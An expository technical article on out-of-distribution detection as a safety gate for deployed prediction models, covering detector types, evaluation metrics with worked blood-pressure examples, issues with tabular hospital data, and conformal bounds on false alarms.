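# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety gate for deployed prediction models

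## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it serves as a gate

Out-of-distribution detection is a family of techniques for recognising when a case given to a prediction model differs from the model's training data. Most prediction models have no such check built in, so they apply the same calculation to any input and return an answer. A detector works alongside the model and scores how unusual each case is. A rule called a gate then turns the score into an action, such as letting the prediction through or holding it back.

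*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from three Dutch hospitals. The researchers trained a separate model on each hospital's records to predict the risk that a patient leaving intensive care would return there or die within seven days. Maasstad Ziekenhuis in Rotterdam performs no cardiac surgery, so its model's training data included no such patients. When the researchers ran that model on heart-surgery patients from Amsterdam University Medical Center, the average predicted risk was 6.0%, while the actual rate was 2.2%. The 6.0% would not have looked unusual to a doctor, because the average prediction for Rotterdam's own patients was 7.0%.

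The researchers deliberately left the models uncalibrated to test how well they worked in a new setting. Even so, the overall average would have hidden most of the problem, because the Rotterdam model's predictions averaged 6.8% across all Amsterdam patients, against an actual 5.9%. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, make the general point that a risk score "may appear routine" even when the training data give it little support.

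Developers often know about such limits and write them down. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a hospital mortality model built without patients under eighteen, and rules out its use on children. A gate could stop the software from scoring a child's record, which the written warning alone does not do.

### What counts as out of distribution

A case is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. "Distribution" here means the joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y. It factors into P(X), which is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X), which is how the outcome depends on the input, and either factor can change.

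Covariate shift is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In a hospital, a new admission protocol or a data-entry error can also cause covariate shift. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, use the term more loosely for any change in the inputs, whether or not their relation to the outcome also changes.

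Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) while the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example, a new treatment might halve the death rate among patients whose measurements have not changed. A detector that sees only the inputs cannot detect this change, a limitation that Lu and Ishwaran acknowledge in their own method. In real cases, the inputs and P(Y|X) can both change. The Amsterdam heart patients may well have had a different relation between measurements and outcome than the Rotterdam patients, but bad extrapolation from the Rotterdam patients would produce the same gap.

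An unknown class is a category absent from training, for which the model cannot give the right label. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives an image of an airplane and can only label it a cat or a dog. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes the same problem in classifiers that identify tumours from chemical marks on DNA, which may give a high-confidence label to a tumour type missing from the reference data. Unknown classes matter less for a model that predicts whether a patient will die or survive, because those are the only two outcomes. Ulmer and colleagues argue that the realistic concern for such a model is an unfamiliar group of patients.

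OOD cases also range from near-OOD, which closely resemble the training data, to far-OOD, which clearly differ from it. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, built both kinds from two American intensive care databases. For far-OOD, they trained on one database and tested on the other. For near-OOD, they split a single database, for instance by treating patients over 70 as ID and younger ones as OOD. Many detectors separated the two databases almost perfectly, but nearly all of them did little better than chance on the age split. The recorded measurements of younger and older patients overlap heavily, even though a doctor would see a forty-year-old and an eighty-year-old as very different patients.

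### Unusual, rare and wrong

A high score does not prove that a case is OOD. Every training distribution has sparse regions, and Li and colleagues point out that an outlier may come from one of these without any shift. For example, a 101-year-old patient is rare but still in-distribution for a model trained on patients over 70. A high score can also come from unusual values in variables unrelated to the outcome, in which case, Lu and Ishwaran note, the training data may still support the prediction.

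Being OOD is also different from getting a wrong prediction. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats the two as separate problems. A model can fail on an ordinary case because the outcome is partly chance, so two patients with identical records may fare differently. A model can also be useful on an OOD case. The Rotterdam model got the Amsterdam heart patients' level of risk wrong, but it ranked them by risk about as well as it ranked its own hospital's patients, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

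*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the right relation between inputs and outcome in some region, for example where classes overlap. Novelty rejection, which is what an OOD gate performs, applies when a case is too unlike the training examples. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) places inherently rare cases under novelty too, alongside distribution shift. This is a fair description of what a gate does in practice, since it will stop some patients aged 101 because such patients are rare.

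### From score to action

The detector first computes a score f(x) for the incoming case x. Dam and colleagues, for instance, used a network that compresses and reconstructs a patient's record, with the reconstruction error as the score. The gate then compares the score with a threshold λ. It treats the case as out-of-distribution (OOD) if f(x) ≥ λ and as in-distribution (ID) otherwise, then takes the action its designers chose for that result.

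The threshold usually comes from a calibration set of ID cases held out from training. A team willing to accept false alarms on 5% of ordinary cases sets λ at the score that only 5% of the calibration cases reach. A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a probability. If 19 of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new case, the new case's p-value is 20/1000, or 0.02, because the new case is itself included in both counts. A gate that refuses everything at or below 0.05 would refuse it. This procedure controls only the false alarms. The number of OOD cases the gate will catch depends on which OOD cases arrive, and nobody knows that in advance. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, call the threshold a "safety-critical design choice" and warn against tuning it on the same OOD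 data that will later serve as the test.

When an input is flagged, the mildest response is to show the prediction with a warning. A stricter gate withholds the prediction, or gives it without the usual explanation. If the gate withholds the prediction, someone has to decide without it. Hendrickx and colleagues assume a human expert will do this, who in the Dutch example would be the intensive care doctor deciding on discharge without a risk score. Hodge and colleagues, writing about autonomous systems, add automatic fallback to a safe mode, and later updates to the data and the model. The expert's time is limited, so the false alarm rate matters even when no false alarm does harm. At a 5% rate, doctors in a unit that discharges 1,000 ordinary patients a year would have to assess 50 of them without a score.

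Some gates need no learned score. *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* presents models that help pool brain-imaging studies. The models predicted well except on one real dataset, which included experiments reporting far more activation sites than any in the simulated training data. The developers had generated the training data themselves, so they knew its exact range and restricted the models to datasets within it. For example, a dataset must contain between 10 and 150 experiments, each with no more than 300 subjects.

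A gate can come before or after the model. Hendrickx and colleagues call a gate that comes before the model a separated rejector, and the cases it rejects never reach the model. Engineers can add one to an existing model of any type and can easily see why it rejected a case. Because it doesn't use the model's prediction, it can detect novel cases but not ambiguous ones. A dependent rejector comes after the model and uses its output, so it can detect both if the model's confidence is informative.

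The inputs used to explain a prediction may be OOD even when the patient is ID. A feature attribution credits each input feature with a share of one prediction. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods, and Dam and colleagues used SHAP to find that albumin levels and oxygen therapy mattered most across their models. Such methods commonly make copies of the case, change one or more feature values in each, and record how the prediction changes. Some copies describe patients who could hardly exist, such as one on full ventilation whose record shows no oxygen therapy.

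### One case or a whole batch

A gate checks each case individually before anyone acts on the prediction, whereas drift monitoring compares a group of recent cases with the training data. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) compared patient cohorts from different years with the training set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Lactate and albumin, two blood measurements, differed significantly from the training set in the 2021 cohort, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but not in the 2023 cohort.

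Checking each input and testing a whole batch catch different problems, so neither can replace the other. If every patient's lactate rises a little, each patient may still look normal even though the batch has clearly shifted. One newborn among a thousand adults hardly changes the batch statistics, yet a gate should stop that case. A batch test also comes too late for the early patients, who receive their predictions before the batch has accumulated.

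### Measuring a detector

Take ten invented patients, five ID and five OOD, in order of score, and a gate with its threshold at 0.60.

| Patient | Origin | OOD score | Gate at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 0.10 | pass |
| B | ID | 0.20 | pass |
| C | ID | 0.30 | pass |
| D | ID | 0.40 | pass |
| E | OOD | 0.55 | pass (missed) |
| F | OOD | 0.70 | flag |
| G | OOD | 0.80 | flag |
| H | ID | 0.88 | flag (false alarm) |
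| I | OOD | 0.90 | flag |
| J | OOD | 0.95 | flag |

The detection rate is the share of OOD cases that the detector flags, here four of five, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of ID cases that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Patient H could be one of the rare but valid cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would catch E without adding a false alarm, but only a reader who can see the "Origin" column knows that.

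AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case scores higher than a randomly chosen ID case. Calculating it does not require choosing a threshold. The table contains 25 such pairs, and the OOD patient scores higher in all but three, where H outscores E, F and G. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 88%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

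AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, which is convenient for comparing detectors but can mislead anyone who has to run one at a single threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a detector on an image classifier, using a threshold that flagged 5% of in-distribution images. The detector had an AUROC of 90% on photographs of house numbers, but it missed 51% of them at that threshold.

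FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Lower is better, and a detector that does no better than chance scores about 95%. Researchers disagree about which class is "positive", and the same scores can give a different FPR95 depending on the choice. If OOD is positive, the threshold must be low enough to flag at least 95% of OOD cases. There are only five here, so it must flag all of them. That requires a threshold of 0.55, which also flags one ID patient in five, so FPR95 is 20%. If ID is positive, the threshold must let at least 95% of ID cases pass, which here means setting it just above H's score of 0.88. The OOD cases E, F and G then pass too, so FPR95 is 60%.

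Both conventions are still in use. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and reward, counts OOD as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and the widely used image benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) count ID as positive. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two without noting the change. An FPR95 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which convention produced it. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

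### From the reject option to the softmax baseline

Classifiers that can decline to answer date back at least to Chow (1957), who studied machines that read characters and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. He worked out the general relation between error and rejection in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The best rule, now known as Chow's rule, is to refuse when the expected penalty for answering is greater than the penalty for refusing. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and r for a refusal. If the most probable label has probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the machine should refuse whenever p is below 1 − r. If the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of that for an error, the machine should answer only when the most probable label has a probability of at least 90%.

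The rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, but there is little reason to trust them far from the training data. Researchers therefore added a second reason to reject a case, its distance from known examples. Hendrickx and colleagues trace the name "distance rejection" to a 1993 paper by Dubuisson and Masson.

OOD detection as a field of deep learning dates from about 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline for later methods. Neural classifiers typically end in a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. The baseline takes the highest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign that the input may be out of distribution. The probabilities were unreliable when read literally, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But correctly classified digits tended to score even higher,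 and ranking inputs by confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

The baseline uses the same quantity as Chow's rule, the probability of the top label, but uses it to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues consider this a basic mistake, because the top probability measures how uncertain the model is about which known label fits, and the model may not be uncertain about that even when the input is out-of-distribution.

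## How detectors score a single case

Detectors differ mainly in whether they compare a case with fixed limits on each feature, the model's own output, or the training data as a whole. An invented example shows why the choice matters. A model is trained on seven patients, with two features each, systolic and diastolic blood pressure in mmHg. A real model would need far more patients, but seven keeps the arithmetic short.

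| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 110 |
| Diastolic | 68 | 76 | 72 | 80 | 88 | 84 | 92 | 88 |

The two pressures rise and fall together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.93. The new patient has the same systolic pressure as patient 2 and the same diastolic pressure as patient 5, so neither value is unusual. The combination is unusual, because the two pressures are only 22 apart, while the gap in the training data runs from 34 to 46. Suppose the gate flags any patient who scores higher than all seven training patients. (A real gate would take its threshold, conformal or otherwise, from a separate calibration set.)

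### Range rules

A range rule stores the lowest and highest training value of each feature. It flags a case if x_j < min_j or x_j > max_j for at least one feature j. The check takes two comparisons per feature and shows which feature caused the flag.

The brain-imaging predictor in *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* works this way. Besides its limits on experiments and subjects, it rejects any dataset in which an experiment reports more than 150 activation sites. The real dataset that it predicted badly had experiments with 634 and 175 sites. When a dataset breaks a limit, the software warns the user and runs the simulation that the predictor was meant to replace, which can take hours. A false alarm therefore only adds computing time. In a sense, rejecting this dataset would have been a false alarm, because one of the three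 models the developers had trained predicted it very well.

The limits mark where the training data end, but the data can be sparse just inside them. Only 2,800 of the predictor's 68,100 simulated training datasets covered the extreme sizes near the upper limits, so a dataset just below those limits passes the check with far fewer similar training examples than a typical dataset has.

A range rule also checks each feature separately, so it accepts any combination of values that are each in range. It passes the new patient because 110 lies between 105 and 135, and 88 lies between 68 and 92.

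### Scores from the model's output

For the logits f_1, …, f_K, a neural classifier's raw outputs for its K classes, softmax gives class i the probability

p_i = e^(f_i) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the OOD score is 1 − max p_i, where p_i is the model's predicted probability for class i. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated these probabilities.

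Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. For example, a mortality model might give one patient logits of 6 for survival and 1 for death, and another patient 2 and −3. The difference is 5 in both cases, so both patients get a 99.3% probability of survival and the same softmax-based OOD score, even though both of the first patient's logits are 4 higher.

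Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the negative of the largest logit, −max f_i, as the score instead. Their main concern was classifiers with hundreds of similar classes. Given an ordinary photo of a dog, such a classifier may split its probability among several breeds, so the top probability is low even though the image is familiar. The largest logit doesn't shrink this way because logits don't have to add up to one.

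The energy score combines all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · log(e^(f_1/T) + … + e^(f_K/T))

where T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. Higher energy means a more unusual input. The two patients above have energies of about −6.0 and −2.0, so this score separates them. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images: an in-distribution photograph and an out-of-distribution picture of a house number. The classifier's top probabilities were 1.00 and 0.99, which are nearly the same, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

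With T = 1, the logarithm of the top probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so the two partly cancel, which is why Liu and colleagues regard softmax confidence as a biased score. Adding the same amount to every logit of a case changes its energy but not its probabilities, and therefore not the training loss. Training therefore gives no direct reason for the energy to match the probability density of the inputs, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does because training lowers the energy of training cases. Whether the energy matches the density has to be tested by experiment.

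Energy also has a more practical flaw. *TriScore* (2026) points out that a trained classifier may give some classes systematically larger logits, even when the evidence for them is no stronger, so the energy partly depends on which class the model predicts. The remedy is to subtract each class's average logit, measured on in-distribution data, before computing the energy.

These refinements are useless for the many tabular models of yes-or-no outcomes, such as logistic regression, that have one output. A single output f is equivalent to logits of 0 and f, so the energy is log(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk of death. Using it as an OOD score would rank patients by predicted risk and flag those with the lowest risk.

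All of these scores rely on the model responding less decisively to unfamiliar inputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues plotted the confidence of three kinds of network on a toy problem with two features. Confidence rose with distance from the training data in two of the networks, while in the third, a transformer, it rose in some directions and fell in others.

### Distances to the training data

A distance-based detector compares the case with the training data directly. Its simplest form measures how far the case lies from the average training case. The detector first standardises each feature by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. In the example, the means are 120 and 80 and the standard deviations are 10 and 8, so the new patient's standardised values are (110 − 120)/10 = −1 and (88 − 80)/8 = +1.

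The new patient's Euclidean distance from the average is √((−1)² + 1²) = 1.41. Patient 1, at −1.5 on both features, has a distance of 2.12, and so does patient 7. By this measure, the new patient is more ordinary than two of the training patients, so the gate lets the case pass.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its general form is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the vector of training means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two standardised features z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, the square of the distance is

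d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

When the correlation is positive, the middle term lowers the distance if a patient's values deviate in the same direction and raises it if they deviate in opposite directions. Here ρ is 13/14, so the new patient's squared distance is (1 + 1.857 + 1)/0.138 = 28, and the distance is 5.29. The largest distance among the training patients is 1.53, and the gate flags the new patient by a wide margin, while the other two checks miss the combination.

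Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to neural classifiers. They measure it on the features from the network's last hidden layer, which are useful for telling classes apart. They compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together, and score a case by its distance to the nearest class mean. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such distributions would produce exactly the softmax form of class probabilities, but other distributions can produce the same form. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, statistically tested the features of real networks and rejected the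 Gaussian assumption.

Mahalanobis++, a later variant, rescales each feature vector to length one before computing the means and covariance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that this stops the score from depending on the vector's original length, and *MahaVar* (2026) adds that the rescaled features fit the Gaussian assumption better.

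The method of Sun and colleagues drops the assumption altogether. It scores a case by its distance to the k-th nearest training case:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

where z is the feature vector of the case, scaled to length one, and z_(k) is that of its k-th nearest neighbour. The rescaling turned out to be essential. In one of their image tests, FPR95 was 61 percentage points worse without it. Familiar images tend to produce longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, so familiar images can lie far apart from each other simply because their vectors are long.

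Standardising the columns is enough preparation for a plain table. Rescaling each patient to length one would be a mistake, because it would erase the difference between a mildly and a severely abnormal patient. On the standardised blood pressures with k = 2, each training patient lies 1.12 from the second-nearest other patient. The new patient lies 1.50 from its second-nearest training patient, so this detector also flags the case. The margin is much smaller than with the Mahalanobis distance, because nearest neighbours capture the correlation only through the empty space around the case. With a sparser training table, that space might not look unusual.

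All of these methods take little time to run. On a classifier with 1,000 image classes, Sun and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds per image for softmax or energy, 10.3 for nearest neighbours and 35.8 for Mahalanobis. Keeping only 1% of the training images cut the nearest-neighbour time to 7.0 milliseconds with about the same detection performance. The nearest-neighbour method still needs stored training cases at run time, which may be a problem when those cases are patients and the software leaves the hospital.

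The Mahalanobis distance requires an invertible covariance matrix, and a matrix estimated from fewer patients than features can't be inverted. Lu and Ishwaran therefore had to leave the ordinary Mahalanobis distance out of their comparison on five gene-expression datasets, which had 475 to 881 features but only 78 to 240 patients.

### Density, reconstruction and isolation

Some detectors try to learn how common each kind of case is. If p(x) is the estimated probability density at x, the natural score is −log p(x). A normalizing flow estimates it with an invertible function g that transforms the training data into a standard Gaussian cloud. The density at x is then

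log p(x) = log N(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

where N is the Gaussian density and the last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes space around x. If g is only allowed to shift, rotate and rescale the data, the resulting score ranks cases exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. A neural network as g can follow curved and irregular shapes as well, at the price of training a second model that is unrelated to the prediction task.

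Estimating density is hard even under good conditions. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) reports tests on synthetic tables with known densities, where each method had to pick the more probable of two points. On mixtures of Gaussians, two kinds of flow were correct 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper's own method was correct 78% of the time. It uses one pretrained model that takes the table as context and needs no training on it. This approach is borrowed from tabular foundation models, for which *CCD* (2026) offers a context-calibrated detector.

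An autoencoder, the kind of detector that Dam and colleagues used, scores a case without estimating a density. It compresses the case, reconstructs it as x̂, and uses the error ‖x − x̂‖² as the score. A network trained on ordinary patients should reconstruct unusual ones poorly, but this is not guaranteed, because the network may also learn to copy kinds of input it never saw in training.

Principal component analysis is the simplest case, using linear functions to compress and reconstruct the data. The seven patients vary mostly along one line, on which both pressures rise together. When each patient's readings are reduced to a position on that line and then reconstructed, the error is at most 0.35 (before squaring, in standardised units). The new patient's position is exactly in the middle of the line, so the reconstruction is the average patient, 120/80. The error is 1.41, and the gate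 flags the patient.

A blood pressure of 200/144 is a medical emergency and far outside the training range. But both values are eight standard deviations above average, so the patient lies exactly on the line and the reconstruction error is zero. Probabilistic principal component analysis fixes this by fitting a full Gaussian density, which also accounts for how far along the line a patient lies. A range rule would catch this patient too, which is a good reason to run one alongside a more elaborate detector.

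The local outlier factor compares the density around a case with the density around its neighbours:

LOF(x) = average local density of the k nearest neighbours / local density of x

A value near 1 means that the case is about as crowded as its neighbours. Comparing a case with its neighbours helps when a hospital has a tight group of routine surgical patients and a looser group of emergencies, because a distance that is normal among the emergencies could be suspicious near the routine group. In the example, with k = 2, the training patients all have a value of 1.0 and the new patient has about 1.3.

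Each tree in an isolation forest picks a random feature, cuts the data at a random value and repeats this until every training case is alone. The method doesn't compute distances or densities. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, explain that the fewer cuts it takes to isolate a case, the more suspicious the case is. The usual score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of cuts and c is the number expected for a sample of that size. Computing time grows in proportion to the amount of data, so the method suits large tables.

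An isolation forest can miss unusual combinations because every cut uses a single feature. One cut between 105 and 110 on systolic pressure isolates patient 1, but no single cut can isolate the new patient, who shares each value with somebody else. Averaged over all possible trees, it takes 2.5 cuts to isolate patient 1 and 3.0 to isolate the new patient. The forest therefore rates the new patient as more ordinary than patient 1, and the gate lets the case pass.

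Diers and Pigorsch instead fit the forest to a classifier's softmax probabilities on held-out data and look for unusual patterns in them. This requires no change to the classifier, but the forest will not flag an out-of-distribution case if the classifier gives it ordinary probabilities.

### A method for regression and survival models

A model that predicts a length of stay or a survival time has no classes, and so no class probabilities or logits. To include the softmax baseline in their comparison, Lu and Ishwaran had to adapt it to measure how far the prediction lies from the average outcome in the training data. This is a poor substitute, since it flags every patient with a very high predicted risk, even if the model has learned from many similar patients.

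OutPro starts from a random forest trained to predict the outcome. Every path through a tree is a rule, such as "feature 1 above 3 and feature 5 below 1", and each rule marks out a box in the space of possible patients. The method uses these boxes in three steps.

1. It selects the features that matter. For each rule it removes the limit on one feature, which enlarges the box, and checks whether the outcomes of the training cases inside change. Features whose removal consistently changes the outcomes get a high priority and a large weight w_s. The rest drop out. The result is a single set of features, S, so the method doesn't have to search through many possible subsets.
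2. It finds comparable training cases. It takes all the rules that contain the new case, again removes one limit at a time, and counts how often each training case appears in the enlarged boxes. A training case ranks high if it appears often and if its appearances are spread evenly over the selected features.
3. It averages the distance from the new case to the K highest-ranked training cases, using only the features in S. With the Manhattan distance, for instance, each distance is the sum of w_s · |x_s − z_s| over those features.

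The second step ranks training cases by W = n · G, where n is the number of times a case appears and G = Σ p_s(1 − p_s) measures how evenly those appearances are spread across features, with p_s as the share that belongs to feature s. With three features and one rule, a training case that appears in all three enlarged boxes has n = 3 and G = 2/3, so W = 2. A case that appears in two has n = 2 and G = 1/2, so W = 1. The first counts as more comparable to the new case even if both are the same ordinary distance from it.

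Lu and Ishwaran first compared OutPro with 15 other detectors on simulated data in which only 5 of 20 features affected the outcome. They shifted the most predictive features by a fixed amount and counted a case as anomalous only if a value left the training data's range of 0 to 1. This rule avoids counting valid cases as anomalous, since only about 3% of cases leave the range at the smallest shift. OutPro ranked best on average at every shift size when it used a distance that multiplies the differences, and its Manhattan version came second.

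The larger test used 61 regression datasets, each with 47 to 1,066 cases and 10 to 124 features, and three kinds of artificial anomaly. Versions of OutPro ranked highest when the anomalies broke the usual relations between features, as the new patient in the example does, and when they lay beyond the observed values. Isolation forest, local outlier factor, ordinary Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours all did better than OutPro when the anomalies only distorted the tails of features within the observed range. On the five gene-expression datasets, OutPro again ranked highest for broken relations, but a nearest-neighbour score ranked first for values beyond the observed range.

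The test design helps OutPro because the researchers altered only the 10% of features most predictive of the outcome, which are the features OutPro is built to examine. They chose these features with a different algorithm, so the test isn't circular, but it doesn't measure how well detectors catch anomalies in the other features. The results are also mostly rankings, which don't show how many anomalies a gate would catch at a given false alarm rate.

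A further experiment tested the parts of the method by comparing five versions by average rank, where lower is better. Plain nearest neighbours on all features had a rank of 4.19. Restricting the same search to the selected features and weighting them improved the rank to 2.33, and the full method reached 1.84. Most of the gain came from choosing and weighting the features. For broken relations, the simpler nearest-neighbour search on selected features beat the full method, with a rank of 1.47 against 2.88. A team that already has a good list of predictive features could get much of the benefit with a few lines of code, although the full method also took less than 30 seconds on the largest of these datasets.

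Lu and Ishwaran also applied OutPro to 6,142 patients who had surgery for oesophageal cancer. They held out patients with deep tumours and affected lymph nodes whose surgeons had removed at least a certain number of nodes, and trained on everyone else. As they raised that number from 0 to 30, the held-out patients looked less and less unusual. Lu and Ishwaran read this as support for removing about 30 nodes when a surgeon suspects a deep tumour, which agrees with earlier survival studies.

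The OOD scores are weak evidence for that advice, so it has to be based on the earlier survival studies. Raising the cutoff moves some held-out patients into the training data. These patients have the same kind of tumour as those still held out, but had fewer nodes removed. The remaining held-out patients would then score as more familiar even if removing nodes had no effect on survival.

### What is special about tables

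The columns of a hospital table have different units and types, many entries are missing, and some columns have nothing to do with the outcome. Each of these properties can change an OOD score by more than a real shift would. The first two don't arise with images, whose pixels all use the same scale and are all present.

**Scaling.** Without standardisation, Euclidean distance depends on the choice of units. If the hospital recorded diastolic pressure in kilopascals, the new patient's deviation of 8 mmHg would become 1.07 kPa and add almost nothing to the distance compared with a systolic deviation of 10 mmHg. The Mahalanobis distance is the same in any units, because the covariance matrix changes along with the data. Changing units doesn't affect isolation forests either. But when standardisation uses the standard deviation, a few extreme training values can inflate it and make later extremes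 look normal. For one nearest-neighbour score, Lu and Ishwaran instead used the median and the median absolute deviation, which extreme values barely affect.

Distances need numbers, so a categorical variable such as admission type is usually one-hot encoded, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes encoding a payment-fraud dataset this way, which ended up with 186 columns. Standardising such columns can make a detector flag every patient in a valid but rare category. If 1% of training patients belong to a category, its column has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and each of those patients lies almost ten standard deviations from the average. Detectors designed for mixed data don't necessarily do better. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested whether one such detector, an autoencoder, could tell one intensive care database from another.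 When trained on one of the databases, it had an AUROC of 57%, while a standard version of the same kind of autoencoder reached 96%.

**Missing values.** Most of the formulas above need a complete record. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with missing values from their benchmark, which is reasonable in a study, but a deployed gate must handle every patient. A common alternative is to fill each gap with the column's average, which can make the score too high or too low. Suppose patient 1 arrives with a systolic pressure of 105 and no diastolic reading. Filling in the average of 80 breaks the usual correlation between the two pressures and raises the Mahalanobis distance from 1.53 to 4.04, so the gate flags an ordinary patient. If both readings are missing, the filled-in record matches the average patient exactly, so a patient with no data gets a distance of zero, the lowest possible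 score. A separate rule that counts missing entries would avoid the second error.

**Irrelevant columns.** Every column adds some random variation to a distance, and enough irrelevant columns can hide a real anomaly. If the blood pressure table had more rows, normally distributed values, and 100 additional columns of pure noise, an ordinary patient's squared Mahalanobis distance would average 102 instead of 2, and the new patient's would average 128 instead of 28. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary patients would be about 127, so the gate would catch the new patient only about half the time. With only the two blood pressure columns, that threshold would be about 6, far below the new patient's 28.

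Selecting the predictive features, as OutPro does, removes this noise, but a feature that looks irrelevant in the training data may matter a lot outside them. The Rotterdam hospital performed no heart surgery, so a heart surgery column in its records would be zero for every training patient. No tree could split on that column, so OutPro would discard it and the detector would ignore the entry that distinguishes the Amsterdam patients. A range rule would flag any patient with a one in that column.

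## What theory proves and rules out

A designer can guarantee a limit on how often a gate stops ordinary cases, whatever detector the gate uses. No comparable guarantee exists for catching OOD cases, and several theorems show why none is possible without further assumptions.

### A bound on false alarms

The guarantee comes from the conformal p-value. For a new case and n calibration cases, this is

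p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The gate flags a case if its p-value is at most α, the false alarm rate the designer accepts. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works with any detector.

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. This holds if the new case and the calibration cases come independently from the same distribution, and if the designer fitted the detector on other data. (A detector fitted on the calibration cases would tend to find them more familiar than any new case.) Now rank the scores from highest to lowest. If there are no ties, the new case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. In place k, it has k − 1 calibration cases above it, so its p-value is k/(n + 1). The gate flags it when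 k is at most α(n + 1), which happens with probability

⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

where the brackets mean rounding down. Ties can only make p larger, so they don't break the bound.

With n = 999 calibration cases and α = 1%, α(n + 1) is 10, so the gate flags a new case if at most nine calibration cases score at least as high. An ordinary case ranks in the top 10 of 1,000 with a probability of exactly 1%. With n = 50, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a gate at the 1% level can never flag anything. It needs at least 99 calibration cases to do so. The false-alarm bound still holds with 50, because a gate that never flags has no false alarms.

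The proof does not involve OOD cases, so the bound does not guarantee any detection rate. A detector that scores every case at random satisfies the assumption, yet at the 1% level with n = 999 it would flag 1% of ordinary cases and 1% of OOD cases.

The bound also holds only on average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, while a hospital has just one. Bates and colleagues show that, for a single set with continuous scores, the false alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. For n = 999 and α = 1%, this is Beta(10, 990), so about 95% of calibration sets give a true false alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. The relative spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nα), where nα is approximately the number of calibration cases above the threshold, here only about ten of the 999.

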